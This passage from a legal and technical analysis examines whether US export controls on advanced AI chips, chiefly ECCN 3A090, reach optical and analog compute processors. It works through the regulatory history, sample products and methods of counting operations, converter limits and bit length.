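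Paragraph a.4 dealt with mixed chips. Suppose a package contained a digital processor that performed 375 TOPS on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 3,000, and an optical engine that performed 225 TOPS, for a score of 1,800. Neither reached the threshold alone, but their combined score of 4,800 did, so the entry covered the package if its data links were fast enough.

Under this text, an exporter hardly needed to decide whether an optical engine was analog or digital. If "engine" meant only the light path, its inputs were analog levels and a.3 applied. If it also included the converters, its inputs and outputs were binary numbers and a.2 arguably applied. For 8-bit numbers, the score was the same either way. Since 2023, the same choice can determine whether the entry covers the product.

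### The 2023 text and the wording in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced all four paragraphs with two, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Both begin with integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" and then set thresholds for TPP and performance density. The Bureau also removed the term "primitive computational unit" and its list of examples. The entry does not define a digital processing unit, and the phrase lacks the quotation marks that the regulations put around defined terms.

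BIS gave no reason for dropping the analog paragraph when it explained the new entry. It responded to public comments on 3A090 under six topics, which concerned routers, programmable chips, data transfer rates, the overlap with an older computer entry and the method of counting operations. Neither the comments, as BIS summarised them, nor its replies mention analog or photonic units. BIS agreed that "operations" was ambiguous, and it wrote the new technical notes with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which advises it on computing controls. The deletion may have been a deliberate narrowing or a side effect of simplifying the calculation.

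BIS has amended the chip controls several times since, including in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and that February with a correction that revised 3A090 itself. Both evidently kept the phrase, because in April 2025 Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) still described 3A090.a as a control on integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units.

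The November 2026 rule probably did not change the phrase either. Morrison Foerster listed no change to the kind of processing unit the entry requires, and restoring the analog clause would have been major news for companies that design analog chips.

### The argument that optical engines fall outside

The argument for exclusion runs as follows:

1. An optical engine multiplies with analog signals.
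2. 3A090 applies only to integrated circuits that have a digital processing unit.
3. BIS deleted the clause that covered analog units.
4. An optical engine is therefore not enough to bring a chip under 3A090.

The first premise is correct for the light path, where the brightness or amplitude of a beam varies continuously. The regulations use "analog" in much the same way in another entry, 3A001.i, which covers certain optical modulators "designed for analog signals", as distinct from modulators that switch light on and off to carry bits.

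The word "digital" in the second premise must also exclude something. In 2022, BIS contrasted it with "analog, multi-value, or multi-level", and the most natural reading of the new text keeps that contrast. BIS used broader wording in 2023 where it wanted a wider scope. ECCN 3A991.p, which covers weaker chips, applies to integrated circuits without requiring a digital unit, and a technical note to 4A090 specifies that "computers" include digital, hybrid and analog computers.

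The deletion is some evidence that BIS meant to change the rule's effect, because lawyers usually presume that intent when an agency changes a rule's wording. BIS also knew about photonic and analog computing, since it had listed both a year earlier. However, the presumption is weaker when an agency rewrites a whole entry for clarity than when it deletes a single phrase. In the same rewrite, BIS removed the separate paragraph for digital primitive units, but nobody would infer from this that digital multipliers are now exempt.

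This argument for exclusion could also apply to an analog electronic chip such as IBM's Hermes, since it does not depend on the use of light. It could also apply to a processor that carries its inputs optically but weights and adds them in analog electronics.

### The argument that the entry still reaches them

One reply treats the optical engine and its converters as a single unit that takes in and returns binary numbers, as a digital multiplier does. The TPP formula partly supports this view, because it defines a MAC by its arithmetic without specifying how the hardware performs it. A customer who sends 8-bit inputs to an accelerator and gets 8-bit results may never need to know that the middle stage was analog.

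This reply is too broad, because almost any analog accelerator that works with a computer needs converters. If converters made an accelerator digital, the word "digital" would exclude almost nothing, and much of the 2022 distinction between digital and analog units would have been pointless.

A better reply accepts that the light path is analog and relies on how the entry counts TPP. A chip needs only one digital processing unit to qualify, but its TPP is "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit", a phrase that omits the word "digital". On this reading, the optical engine's operations count toward the threshold as long as the chip also has a digital unit.

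The entry's wording is somewhat ambiguous. It covers circuits "having" digital processing units "having" a TPP of 4,800 or more, so the TPP could be that of the digital units or of the whole circuit. If it is that of the digital units, the optical operations are not counted. The technical notes favour the whole circuit, because they require the exporter to calculate a TPP for each processing unit on the chip and add them up. Leaving out the optical unit means reading a limit into that instruction. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that the notes refer only to digital units, because the entry has already established that the units are digital.

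Note 1 to 3A090 (not the Note 1 to 3A090.a that deals with foundries) supports the broad reading less than it first appears to. The note lists kinds of chip that the entry includes, among them in-memory processors and co-processors (chips that take over part of a main processor's work). Many in-memory processors multiply with analog currents inside a memory array, but others are fully digital, and the list could refer only to those. BIS also carried the list over from 2022, when the entry still had an analog paragraph.

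The same note refers to a list of integrated circuits in 3A001.a, which includes "optical integrated circuits". An exporter therefore cannot argue that a chip falls outside 3A090 simply because its circuits carry light, but the reference does not make optical circuits digital.

The stated purpose of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supports a broad reading, but it is a weak reason for ignoring the word "digital" in the entry. BIS said the new paragraphs expanded the control compared with 2022 and were meant to cover chips useful for training advanced AI models. Exempting a powerful optical accelerator would fit badly with that aim. However, the expansion BIS described concerned electronic chips that fell just below the old thresholds, and BIS also wanted criteria that companies could apply without guesswork.

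Based on the texts taken together, an optical engine is probably not a digital processing unit, but its operations probably count if it shares an integrated circuit with one.

### Four products

The table compares a narrow reading, in which only digital units count toward TPP, with a broad one, in which all units count if the chip has a digital unit. The two readings give the same result for some products and different results for others.

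| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Optical die shipped without its digital controller die | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
| Optical and digital dies in one package | Digital die's own score decides | Combined score decides |
| Free-space optical machine | Outside, unless a digital chip in it reaches the limit | Same |
| GPU with an optical co-processor in its package | GPU's own score decides | Combined score decides |

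A company could ship optical dies and controller dies to a customer as separate products. The optical die contains waveguides, modulators and detectors, but no digital logic. It therefore has no digital processing unit, and even the broad reading does not cover it. The controller die is digital, but if it only drives modulators, converts signals and compares results with a threshold, it performs no MACs and has a TPP of zero. Neither die would then meet 3A090, although together they might make a powerful accelerator. The customer would need to do precise packaging work to join them.

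In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a presumption that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a, which could be a separate obstacle for a foundry. A controller die made on an advanced process could require a licence until its maker overcame the presumption, even if the die did no multiplication. A chip made on an older process, such as PACE's 28-nanometre control chip, should not raise that problem.

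The regulations treat some packages with several dies as single chips. The list in 3A001.a includes "multichip integrated circuits", and the definition of applicable die area in 3A090 refers to logic dies in the plural. An optical die and a digital die bonded together can therefore be one integrated circuit, and the choice of how to read "digital processing unit" matters most in this case.

If a package's optics perform all of its MACs, at 300 trillion per second on 8-bit inputs, its TPP depends on whether optical operations count. It is 4,800 if they do, which puts the package under 3A090.a, and zero if they do not.

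The broad reading still requires a digital processing unit somewhere in the package, and the entry does not specify how much a circuit must do to be one. PACE's electronics compare 64 results with programmable thresholds and assemble the next input vector. This is digital processing in any ordinary sense, even though it involves no multiplication. A package that held only converters and a few registers for storing settings would have a stronger case for falling outside the entry. A designer could exploit this by moving the remaining digital work to a neighbouring chip, though the system would be somewhat slower and use more energy.

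An exporter of such a package would take a considerable risk by relying only on the narrow reading. The regulations allow companies to ask BIS for a formal classification or an advisory opinion, and a ruling on one mixed package would clarify the status of many others.

Lumai's servers send light through open space between separate optical components. 3A090 covers only integrated circuits, and such an optical engine is hard to describe as one. 3A001 describes a microcircuit as elements "indivisibly associated on or within a continuous structure", and lenses, light sources and pixel arrays with gaps between them do not obviously fit that description. Some components, such as a detector array with its converters, may be integrated circuits, but none performs the whole multiplication alone.

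ECCN 4A090 does not close this gap. It covers computers that contain integrated circuits "any of which meets or exceeds the limit in 3A090.a", so at least one chip has to reach the limit. The technical note includes analog and hybrid computers, but the same condition applies to them. The note makes sense even if every qualifying chip is digital, because an analog computer can contain a digital processor that reaches the limit.

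A free-space server could still come under 4A090 because of such a processor, and Lumai's server contains one. If a free-space server's host chip exceeded the 3A090.a threshold, the whole server would need a licence wherever 4A090 requires one, however little the optics contributed. BIS also limits 4A090 to general-purpose computers, so a machine that could only solve one kind of optimisation problem might fall outside it for that reason too. A server that runs language models through ordinary software probably would not be excluded this way.

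**A GPU with an optical co-processor.** A GPU has digital processing units. Adding an optical co-processor can make a legal difference for a weaker chip, but not for one as powerful as Nvidia's H200, whose TPP is already more than three times the threshold.

A data-centre GPU with a TPP of 2,200 and an applicable die area of 800 square millimetres has a performance density of 2.75, so it falls outside both paragraphs. If an optical unit in the same package adds 400, the TPP rises to 2,600. If the optical die adds nothing to the applicable die area, the density rises to 3.25 and the package falls under 3A090.b. On the narrow reading, the package stays outside. The instruction to add up all processing units is most persuasive here, because the entry clearly applies to GPUs.

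The result is different when the GPU and the optical unit are in separate packages on a circuit board. In reply to a comment about 4A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that 3A090 and 4A090 control items by the performance of a single chip and do not add up performance across several. If neither package reaches the limit, the board does not either. Q.ANT's demonstration, in which its photonic chip worked alongside an AMD GPU, would presumably be assessed chip by chip.

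### Other entries that could cover an optical compute chip

A chip that falls outside 3A090 can still be on the Commerce Control List under ECCN 3A991.p.1, which covers integrated circuits that perform 8 TOPS or more and are not covered by any other entry. This entry applies regardless of bit length and does not require a digital unit, so the dispute about analog computing hardly matters here. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined TOPS for this purpose as twice the MacTOPS, summed over all processing units.

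Even a modest optical chip can reach that level. A 64 × 64 array processing one vector per nanosecond would perform about 4.1 trillion MACs per second, or 8.2 TOPS. A 128 × 128 array at the same rate would perform about 33 TOPS. Under the narrow reading of 3A090, most of the serious on-chip optical accelerators would therefore fall under 3A991, unless 3A001 applied.

Classification under 3A991.p has much lighter consequences, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the entry for anti-terrorism reasons, which in 2022 meant a licence requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea. The entry does not by itself require a licence for China, but a separate control that BIS created in 2022 requires one for certain listed items destined for a supercomputer there.

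ECCN 3A001 is stricter. BIS controls most of it for national security reasons, and the licence exception that frees many shipments of these chips to other countries does not extend to China. An optical integrated circuit counts as an integrated circuit under 3A001.a, but it also has to match one of the numbered paragraphs. In the 2023 text, several are relevant:

- **3A001.a.6** covers optical circuits designed for signal processing that contain a laser diode, a light detector and waveguides. A chip that takes its light from an external laser lacks the first of these, and a free-space machine may lack the waveguides.
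- **3A001.a.9** covers "neural network integrated circuits" and has no performance threshold. Read literally, it could include any chip built for neural networks. But 3A991.p covers only chips outside 3A001, and its notes name neural processors, so BIS must regard at least some of them as falling outside a.9.
- **3A001.a.12** covers processors that perform a fast Fourier transform within a set time, which is half a millisecond for 1,024 points. Q.ANT's Gen 2+, which computes Fourier transforms in one optical pass, might well be quick enough. But the fast Fourier transform is a particular step-by-step algorithm, and optics can produce the same result without it.
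- **3A001.a.14** covers chips that convert analog signals to digital ones and then store or process them. At a resolution of 8 or 9 bits, the sampling rate must exceed 1.3 billion samples per second.

The last paragraph, a.14, is the most likely to matter in practice. An optical package that reads its results through 8-bit converters at 10 billion samples per second, and processes them digitally, matches a.14 even if its total computing power is small. The rate that counts is that of the fastest single channel, unless the converters take turns sampling one signal, so 64 separate channels at 1 billion samples per second each stay below the limit. A design with 4-bit output is below the minimum resolution at any speed.

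ECCN 3A001.i covers optical modulators rather than processors. It applies to electro-optic modulators for analog signals if they lose no more than 3 decibels of light (about half) and have a low half-wave voltage, which is the voltage that delays the light by half a wavelength.

| Maximum operating frequency | Half-wave voltage, measured at 1 GHz or below | Half-wave voltage, measured above 1 GHz |
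|---|---|---|
| Above 10 GHz, below 20 GHz | Less than 2.7 volts | Less than 4 volts |
| 20 GHz or above | Less than 3.3 volts | Less than 5 volts |

A modulator built only for PACE's 1-gigahertz clock would be too slow for the entry to cover. Neurophos's planned 56 gigahertz is well above the entry's upper frequency threshold, so the outcome would depend on the loss and voltage of its modulators. The entry applies more clearly to modulators sold as components than to a finished processor that contains thousands of them and mainly multiplies matrices. An exporter who argues that an optical engine is analog, and so outside 3A090, would find it hard to deny that the modulators feeding it are "designed for analog signals".

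The 3A090 thresholds could still apply to an optical engine that matches 3A001. Paragraph 3A001.z covers any item described in 3A001 that "meets or exceeds the performance parameters in 3A090". TPP and performance density are clearly performance parameters, but the presence of a digital processing unit arguably is not. If so, an optical package that matched a.14 and had a TPP of 4,800 would be a 3A001.z item, and under the 2023 text it would need a licence for the same destinations as a 3A090 chip. However, BIS added the .z paragraphs to clarify how existing controls applied to chips listed elsewhere, and gave no sign that it meant to restore the analog clause through them.

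ECCN 4A004.c, an older control on "optical computers", covers only computers whose logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices, so it probably excludes machines that convert the signal back to electronic form after each multiplication.

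## Counting the operations of an optical multiplier

If 3A090 applies to an optical processor, its maker has to calculate MacTOPS, the processor's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per second. This is simple for an array whose weights a user can set one by one, but much harder for optics with permanent weights. For a lens that performs a Fourier transform, standard counting methods give answers that differ by a factor of more than 80,000.

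The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this definition when it reprinted the entry in February 2025, and its November 2026 rule very probably left the definition unchanged.

### The ordinary count

An array with N inputs and M outputs holds N × M weights. Each time a new input vector arrives, every weight multiplies one input and every product joins one of the M sums, which makes N × M MACs. If f new vectors arrive per second, the array performs N × M × f MACs per second. If K separate vectors pass through at the same time, for example on different wavelengths, the rate is K times as high:

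```
MacTOPS = N × M × f × K / 10^12
```

A 64 × 64 array with one channel, running at 1 gigahertz, performs 4,096 MACs per nanosecond. Its MacTOPS is 4.096, or 8.2 TOPS on a data sheet. With 8-bit inputs, its TPP is 2 × 4.096 × 8, or about 66.

Reaching a TPP of 4,800 at 8 bits takes 300 trillion MACs per second. At 1 gigahertz, that requires 300,000 weights, so the smallest square array that qualifies has 548 inputs and 548 outputs. Arrays that run at higher clock rates can be much smaller.

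| New vectors per second | TPP of a 64 × 64 array | Side needed for 1,600 | Side needed for 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66 | 317 | 548 |
| 10 billion | 655 | 100 | 174 |
| 50 billion | 3,277 | 45 | 78 |

A large array can reach 4,800 even at a low vector rate. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, the largest size Lumai lists for its free-space optics, would reach it at 72 million vectors per second.

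The rate f is how often new vectors enter the array, which can differ from the clock speed. PACE has a 1-gigahertz clock, but its loop takes 3 nanoseconds to return each result as an input. Counting one vector per loop gives 2.7 TOPS, instead of the 8.2 TOPS from counting one per clock tick, and the 8-TOPS threshold of 3A991.p lies between the two. Since the definition refers to a theoretical peak, the higher figure applies if the hardware can accept an unrelated vector on every tick.

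Some designs feed the inputs in one after another, as in photoelectric multiplication, where inputs and weights both arrive as light. Each detector performs one MAC per time step. A row of 1,000 detectors running at 10 billion steps per second performs 10 trillion MACs per second, however many columns the matrix has.

Many digital chips add dozens of products in one step, using a tree of adders, and their makers still count each product as a MAC. This practice weakens an objection that an exporter might raise, that no part of an optical array performs D = A × B + C because a detector adds all the products at once and never holds a running total.

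Counting the operations inside the optics would be a different mistake. An interferometer mesh for a 64 × 64 matrix has 4,032 interferometers in its two triangular or rectangular networks, and each multiplies a pair of amplitudes by a 2 × 2 matrix, which takes four multiplications. Including the 64 in the column between the networks, the mesh performs 16,192 multiplications to produce a result that takes 4,096 MACs by the ordinary method. Similarly, a design with two detectors per output, one for positive and one for negative contributions, forms two products for every signed weight.

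Neither of these should raise the TPP. A digital 8-bit multiplier works by adding up to eight shifted copies of a number, and nobody counts those additions separately. For both digital and optical multipliers, the sensible unit to count is the multiplication the user asked for.

### The 2022 rule and the trouble with "operations"

Under the original text of 3A090, each output update by a unit with N inputs counted as 2N − 1 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security also treated each modifiable weight inside the unit as an input.

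With fixed weights, the rule's count matches ordinary arithmetic. A 64-term dot product, which is one row of a 64 × 64 matrix times a vector, takes 64 multiplications and 63 additions, or 127 operations (2 × 64 − 1). If the weights are adjustable, the unit has 128 inputs under the rule, and the same dot product counts as 255 operations (2 × 128 − 1).

The rule therefore gave a programmable optical array almost twice its current score. At 1 gigahertz, a 64 × 64 array with adjustable weights performed 16.3 TOPS by this count, which was multiplied by 8, the factor for analog units, to give a score of 131. A square array with adjustable weights had to be 388 × 388 to reach 4,800. With fixed weights, it had to be 548 × 548, the same as under the current formula.

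The count also depended on how the exporter divided the row into units. BIS listed MAC units among its examples. A MAC unit has three inputs, A, B and C, so it performs five operations under the 2N − 1 rule. An exporter who divided the row into 64 MAC units would count 320 operations.

| Method for a 64-term dot product | Operations |
|---|---|
| 2022 rule, one unit, fixed weights | 127 |
| Data-sheet convention, two per MAC | 128 |
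| 2022 rule, one unit, adjustable weights | 255 |
| 2022 rule, 64 separate MAC units | 320 |

Companies that commented on the 2022 rule had broader complaints. One wrote that TOPS relied on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry used inconsistently, and another asked for a formula. The 2022 notes did list kinds of operation, such as integer and floating-point arithmetic, but the list also included "bit-manipulation operations", which a third commenter pointed out could mean almost any data processing.

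One commenter argued that programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate, because what they do depends on how the user configures them. A programmable interferometer mesh is similar, since the same hardware can multiply a matrix, filter a signal or route light between fibres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security considered compiling a practitioner's guide to the old calculation, but rewrote the notes instead. The notes now refer to one computation, the multiply-accumulate (MAC), instead of "operations" in general, so comparisons, shifts and additions on their own no longer count.

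This removed two of the old difficulties for an optical array. Adjustable weights no longer double the score, and how the array is divided into units hardly matters. An array that performs 4,096 MACs per nanosecond has the same TPP whether the exporter calls it one unit or 4,096.

The 2022 definition included units without adjustable weights, so it covered those with permanent weights, but the current notes have no equivalent passage.

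### Theoretical peaks and makers' claims

The notes contain two rules for finding the rate. The exporter must calculate MacTOPS at the maximum value theoretically possible, and the rate is assumed to be the highest that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. (In the February 2025 printing, "a manual" came out as "annual".)

The two figures are usually the same for a graphics processor but can differ widely for a new optical chip. Neurophos's projection of 470 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second implies a TPP of 1.88 million, while one of its planned 1,000 × 1,000 arrays would have a TPP of 448,000. Both are far above the threshold, so the gap would not affect the chip's classification, but a similar gap could affect the classification of a smaller product.

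If the claim is higher than the calculated peak, the safest reading is that the claim counts. The word "assumed" might allow an exporter to prove that the brochure was wrong, but the notes do not describe how. If the claim is lower, the calculation still applies, so a company could not avoid the rule by advertising a lower figure. Many research chips have neither a manual nor a brochure, and a journal article or press release is not obviously either one, which leaves only the calculation.

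Peak rates ignore idle time, so a graphics processor that spends half its time waiting for memory still gets its full score. The same applies to an optical array whose weights change slowly. Suppose that a 64 × 64 array runs at 1 gigahertz and its heaters take 10 microseconds to settle after each change of matrix. Its theoretical peak corresponds to a TPP of 66, regardless of how often the matrix changes. If each matrix multiplies 1,000 vectors, the array computes for 1 microsecond in every 11, and its average performance corresponds to a TPP of about 6. If each matrix multiplies a million vectors, the average is about 65.

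An optical array whose weights change slowly still has a definite operation count, but the count makes it look as capable as a digital chip that can change both factors in every cycle. This difference matters most for training, where the weights change after every batch of examples.

TPP is harder to calculate when the converters are slower than the modulators. Suppose a 64 × 64 array has modulators that can switch 50 billion times per second, but each of its DACs supplies only 10 billion values per second. At 8 bits, its TPP is 3,277 if calculated from the modulators' speed and 655 if calculated from the converters' speed.

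When the converters are part of the integrated circuit, they limit its theoretical peak, so 655 is the better answer. An optical array cannot store analog values, and if the DACs have not produced a new vector, the light just repeats the previous multiplication. Memory, by contrast, has no effect on a graphics processor's peak, because the processor can reach that peak, at least briefly, on numbers already in its registers.

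If the optical die ships without converters, the buyer can connect faster ones. The modulators and detectors are then the only limit on speed within the product, so a count of 3,277 is easier to defend. The same die could have a higher count alone than in a finished package, although on its own it probably falls outside 3A090 because it has no digital processing unit.

### Meteor-1 and the counting of wavelengths

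The Chinese chip Meteor-1 shows how much these choices can matter. The Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics presented it in 2025 and claimed a theoretical peak of 2,560 TOPS at an optical clock rate of 50 gigahertz. With 8-bit inputs, that would be a TPP of 20,480, compared with about 15,800 for Nvidia's H200.

If the institute counted each MAC as two operations, its claim implies 25,600 MACs per clock cycle. The chip handles about 100 wavelengths, so each wavelength accounts for about 256 MACs, as many as a 16 × 16 array performs. An array of that size is tiny, and nearly all of the claimed performance comes from sending about 100 vectors through it at once, 50 billion times per second.

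| Wavelengths in use | TPP at 1 GHz | TPP at 10 GHz | TPP at 50 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 41 | 205 |
| 100 | 410 | 4,096 | 20,480 |

Wavelengths should count when each carries its own vector, even though they share the same hardware, because a digital chip would need additional MACs to match the results from each one. In a microring weight bank, however, each wavelength carries one entry of a single vector, so the wavelengths are already included in N, and including them again as K would count them twice.

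A system with 16 inputs and 16 outputs per wavelength needs 1,600 modulators and 1,600 detectors to use all 100 wavelengths. Each modulator and detector needs a converter that runs at 50 billion samples per second. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated that a fast ADC uses 50 femtojoules per level. At that rate, the ADCs alone would draw at least 1,000 watts for 8-bit output. The peak is physically possible, but only with a large system of lasers, modulators and converters around the chip.

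An exporter of the complete system would need to count only the channels and speed that its electronics support. With 100 wavelengths at 10 gigahertz, the TPP would be 4,096, which is below the main threshold. But if a brochure repeated the figure of 2,560 TOPS, the TPP under the claim rule would be 20,480.

The choice also affects the data-centre control. At the claimed peak, it would take at least 586 systems to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 that Morrison Foerster reported. At 1 gigahertz, each system would have a TPP of 410 and fall outside the control altogether.

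### Weights that never change

ACCEL, the Chinese chip that places a diffractive stage in front of analog electronics, has an even higher claimed speed. In *Nature* in 2023, its designers at Tsinghua University reported 4.6 quadrillion operations per second and attributed more than 99% of them to the optics. At 8 bits, that would give a TPP of 36,800, more than twice the H200's. If only the electronic operations counted, the TPP would be below 368.

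Yet ACCEL is far from being a replacement for an H200. It classifies images, and its optical weights are fixed in the pattern of a diffractive layer. Its designers reported a delay of 72 nanoseconds per image. At the claimed speed, that allows about 330 million operations, roughly the number needed for a dense matrix connecting 160,000 points of light to 1,024 detectors. Using those operations for a different matrix would require replacing the layer.

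The operations of an optical multiplier with fixed weights should arguably count. A digital chip with a neural network's weights permanently wired into its circuits would still perform MACs, and its maker would certainly advertise them. The definition of MacTOPS does not require both A and B to vary, and the entry covers application-specific chips.

The argument against counting a diffractive layer's operations starts with the definition of bit length, which refers to the "inputs to the multiply operation", in the plural. In a diffractive layer, only the light is an input, and the other factor is the shape of a solid object. An engineer can count the multiplications in a hard-wired digital chip because it has a binary number for each weight and a circuit for each multiplication, but a diffractive layer has neither.

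Counting every fixed optical transformation would also lead to absurd results. Suppose a sheet of frosted glass sits between a scene and a camera sensor, spreading light from each of a million points over a million pixels. Each pixel then records a weighted sum of a million brightnesses. At 1,000 images per second, that is a quadrillion MACs per second, or a TPP of 16,000 at 8 bits. If the sensor chip contained a digital processor, it would seem to count as an advanced AI chip because of the glass.

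ACCEL differs from frosted glass because its designers trained its pattern to do something useful. But the notes contain no test of usefulness, and adding one would undermine the aim of the 2023 revision, which was to replace judgement with what the Bureau of Industry and Security called objective criteria.

An exporter who accepts that fixed weights count still has to decide how many there are. If the designer can adjust 160,000 features of the layer, the count could be 160,000, or it could be the roughly 164 million entries of the equivalent dense matrix, which are closely related to one another. A computer could simulate the spread of light from one plane of 160,000 points to the next with two fast Fourier transforms and one multiplication per point. This takes about 29 million operations, less than a tenth of the claimed number per image.

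For ACCEL, a TPP of 36,800 and one close to zero are both defensible. Its classification may not depend on which is used, since its electronics are largely analog and 3A090 requires a digital processing unit. Classifying a digital chip with a similar optical stage in front of it would require deciding how to count the optical operations.

### Fourier transforms and convolutions

A lens can perform a two-dimensional Fourier transform. If an image is encoded in coherent light at one focal plane, the pattern at the opposite focal plane represents the image's component frequencies. The lens has no adjustable weights and no separate multiplications to count. Its work can be measured only by the number of MACs a computer would need for the same transform, which depends on the algorithm.

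For an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, there are at least three reasonable choices:

- The direct method treats the transform as one enormous matrix. Each of the 1,048,576 outputs depends on all 1,048,576 inputs, so it takes about 1.1 trillion complex MACs.
- The row-and-column method transforms every row directly, then every column of the result. It takes about 2.1 billion complex MACs.
- The fast Fourier transform repeatedly splits the problem in half and reuses partial results. It takes about 10.5 million small steps, each with one complex multiplication and two complex additions.

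A complex number has two parts, so one complex MAC takes four ordinary MACs. Each step of the fast method takes ten ordinary operations, or five MACs. The results below are for a system that handles 1,000 images per second with 8-bit numbers.

| Algorithm for comparison | MacTOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4,398 | about 70,000 |
| Row and column | 8.6 | about 137 |
| Fast Fourier transform | 0.05 | about 0.8 |

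The requirement to use the maximum theoretically possible value favours the direct method. A maker who wants to advertise a large number would also choose that method, and the claim rule would then adopt the number. The fast method is a far better measure of usefulness, because a buyer would use it on a digital chip, where the work needs less than one point of TPP rather than 70,000.

The rule about sparsity does not help here, because a Fourier transform matrix has no zeros to skip. The fast Fourier transform saves work by using the regular pattern of the matrix's entries.

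An ordinary weight matrix does not have this problem. Its entries can take any value, so a computer has to multiply each one by the corresponding input. Faster algorithms exist for multiplying two large matrices, but chip makers count operations by the ordinary method, and the data-sheet convention in the notes follows them.

Elsewhere on the Control List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoids the difficulty of counting operations by measuring time, which works equally well for a lens and a digital circuit. In 2022, BIS listed processors for the fast Fourier transform under 3A991.e if they completed a 1,024-point complex transform in less than 1 millisecond. Entry 3A001.a.12 has a stricter limit of the same kind.

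Adding a programmable mask between two lenses produces a convolution, in which each output pixel is a weighted sum of the pixels around the matching input pixel. The user can choose the weights, and the number of MACs depends on how many pixels each sum includes. With a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, common in image-recognition networks, a 1,024 × 1,024 image takes 9.4 million MACs. If the neighbourhood is as large as the image, the same optics do the equivalent of 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 images per second and 8 bits, the TPP is 0.15 for the smaller neighbourhood and about 17,600 for the larger. Under a strict reading, the higher figure would apply even if no customer ever used a neighbourhood of that size.

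### Complex-valued light

Coherent designs, such as the original interferometer meshes, control both the height of a light wave and its timing. Together these represent a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. Multiplying two of them involves four ordinary multiplications:

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

If a 64 × 64 coherent array uses complex inputs, weights and outputs, each of its 4,096 complex MACs is equivalent to four real-valued MACs. At 1 gigahertz and 8 bits per part, its TPP would be 262 instead of 66. A square array would reach a TPP of 4,800 with a side of 274, half the side needed if each complex MAC counted as one.

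The current notes do not mention complex numbers. The 2022 notes counted the "scalar constituents" of composite operations, meaning the ordinary arithmetic inside a vector or matrix operation, and the same approach would give four MACs here. Another reason to count this way is that digital processors carry out complex multiplication with ordinary multipliers that already count toward TPP.

Counting each complex multiplication as four real MACs is justified only if the system can use all four. Many systems encode real numbers and measure only the output's power, which discards its phase. These systems perform one useful MAC per weight, even though the light behaves as a complex wave. A system with complex inputs and weights that reads only the real part of each output performs two useful MACs per weight, because it needs ac − bd but not ad + bc.

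The theoretical peak should therefore depend on the modulators and detectors in the product. An exporter can tell from the design whether these components handle both parts of a complex number. If the optical die ships without them, the count remains ambiguous, but by a factor of four at most.

### Designs with and without a definite count

The count is definite when the user can set each weight independently, which fixes the number of MACs per vector, and the electronics deliver new inputs at a known maximum rate.

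| Design | MACs per update | Status of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbar, microring bank or mesh with adjustable real weights | N × M | Definite |
| The same array with K separate vectors on K wavelengths | N × M × K | Definite if the product includes the converters |
| Inputs and weights both supplied as light | One per detector per time step | Definite |
| Coherent array with adjustable complex weights | 1 to 4 times N × M | Definite once the detection method is known |
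| Convolution with a programmable mask | Depends on the neighbourhood | A clear maximum, but often unrealistic |
| Fixed diffractive layer | Zero up to the dense equivalent | Not definite |
| Lens performing a Fourier transform | Depends on the algorithm | Not definite |

A processor that runs language models has to load many different blocks of weights, so most optical accelerators offered for that purpose meet the condition on weights. The designs without a definite operation count are mainly specialised devices for images and signals. Their makers can advertise very large numbers of operations, but the devices are of little use for training or running large AI models.

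## The bit length of an analog optical signal

Even with a definite MAC rate, an optical processor's TPP depends on the bit length of the operation. At a given rate, a bit length of 16 produces four times the TPP of a bit length of 4. The bit length of a digital multiplier is obvious because its inputs are strings of bits, but a beam of light can have any brightness up to its maximum. An exporter therefore has to derive the bit length from the converters, the measured accuracy or the software, which often give different values.

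### The 2022 and 2023 definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided the problem in the 2022 text of 3A090 by telling exporters to multiply an analog unit's TOPS by 8, whatever the unit's actual precision. For digital units, the multiplier was the highest bit length of any input or output of the operation.

The digital definition was awkward because it included outputs, and a sum of products needs more bits than the numbers being multiplied. Read literally, it gave a bit length of 32 to a chip that multiplied 8-bit numbers and returned a 32-bit total. At 600 TOPS, that chip would have scored 19,200, although the rule's own example gave 4,800 for 600 trillion integer operations at 8 bits.

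In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security redefined the bit length as the largest bit length among the inputs to the multiplication, so the size of the result no longer affects it. The same revision deleted the analog paragraph, including its factor of 8.

| Unit | Bit length in 2022 | Bit length since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, 8-bit inputs and 32-bit result | 32, read literally | 8 |
| Analog, precise to about 4 bits | 8 | No specific rule |
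| Analog, precise to about 12 bits | 8 | No specific rule |

The 2023 definition very probably remains in force, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still relied on it in January 2026.

### Why light has no bit length of its own

An 8-bit number has one of 256 values. Digital circuits preserve the value by restoring every signal to a clean one or zero at each step. Analog optics does not restore the signal, so any disturbance between the modulator and the detector stays in the result. The machine's precision therefore depends on how many levels of brightness the detector can distinguish.

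Engineers express this as the effective number of bits (ENOB), the bit length of an ideal converter with the same signal-to-noise ratio:

```
ENOB = (SNR − 1.76) / 6.02
```

In the formula b = (SNR − 1.76)/6.02, b is the number of bits and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. The constants come from the rounding error of an ideal converter, which divides its range into 2^b steps of width q. The error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −q/2 and q/2, which gives a noise power of q²/12. A sine wave that fills the range has a power of (2^b × q)²/8. Dividing the signal power by the noise power gives 1.5 × 4^b, or 6.02b + 1.76 in decibels, and solving for b gives the formula.

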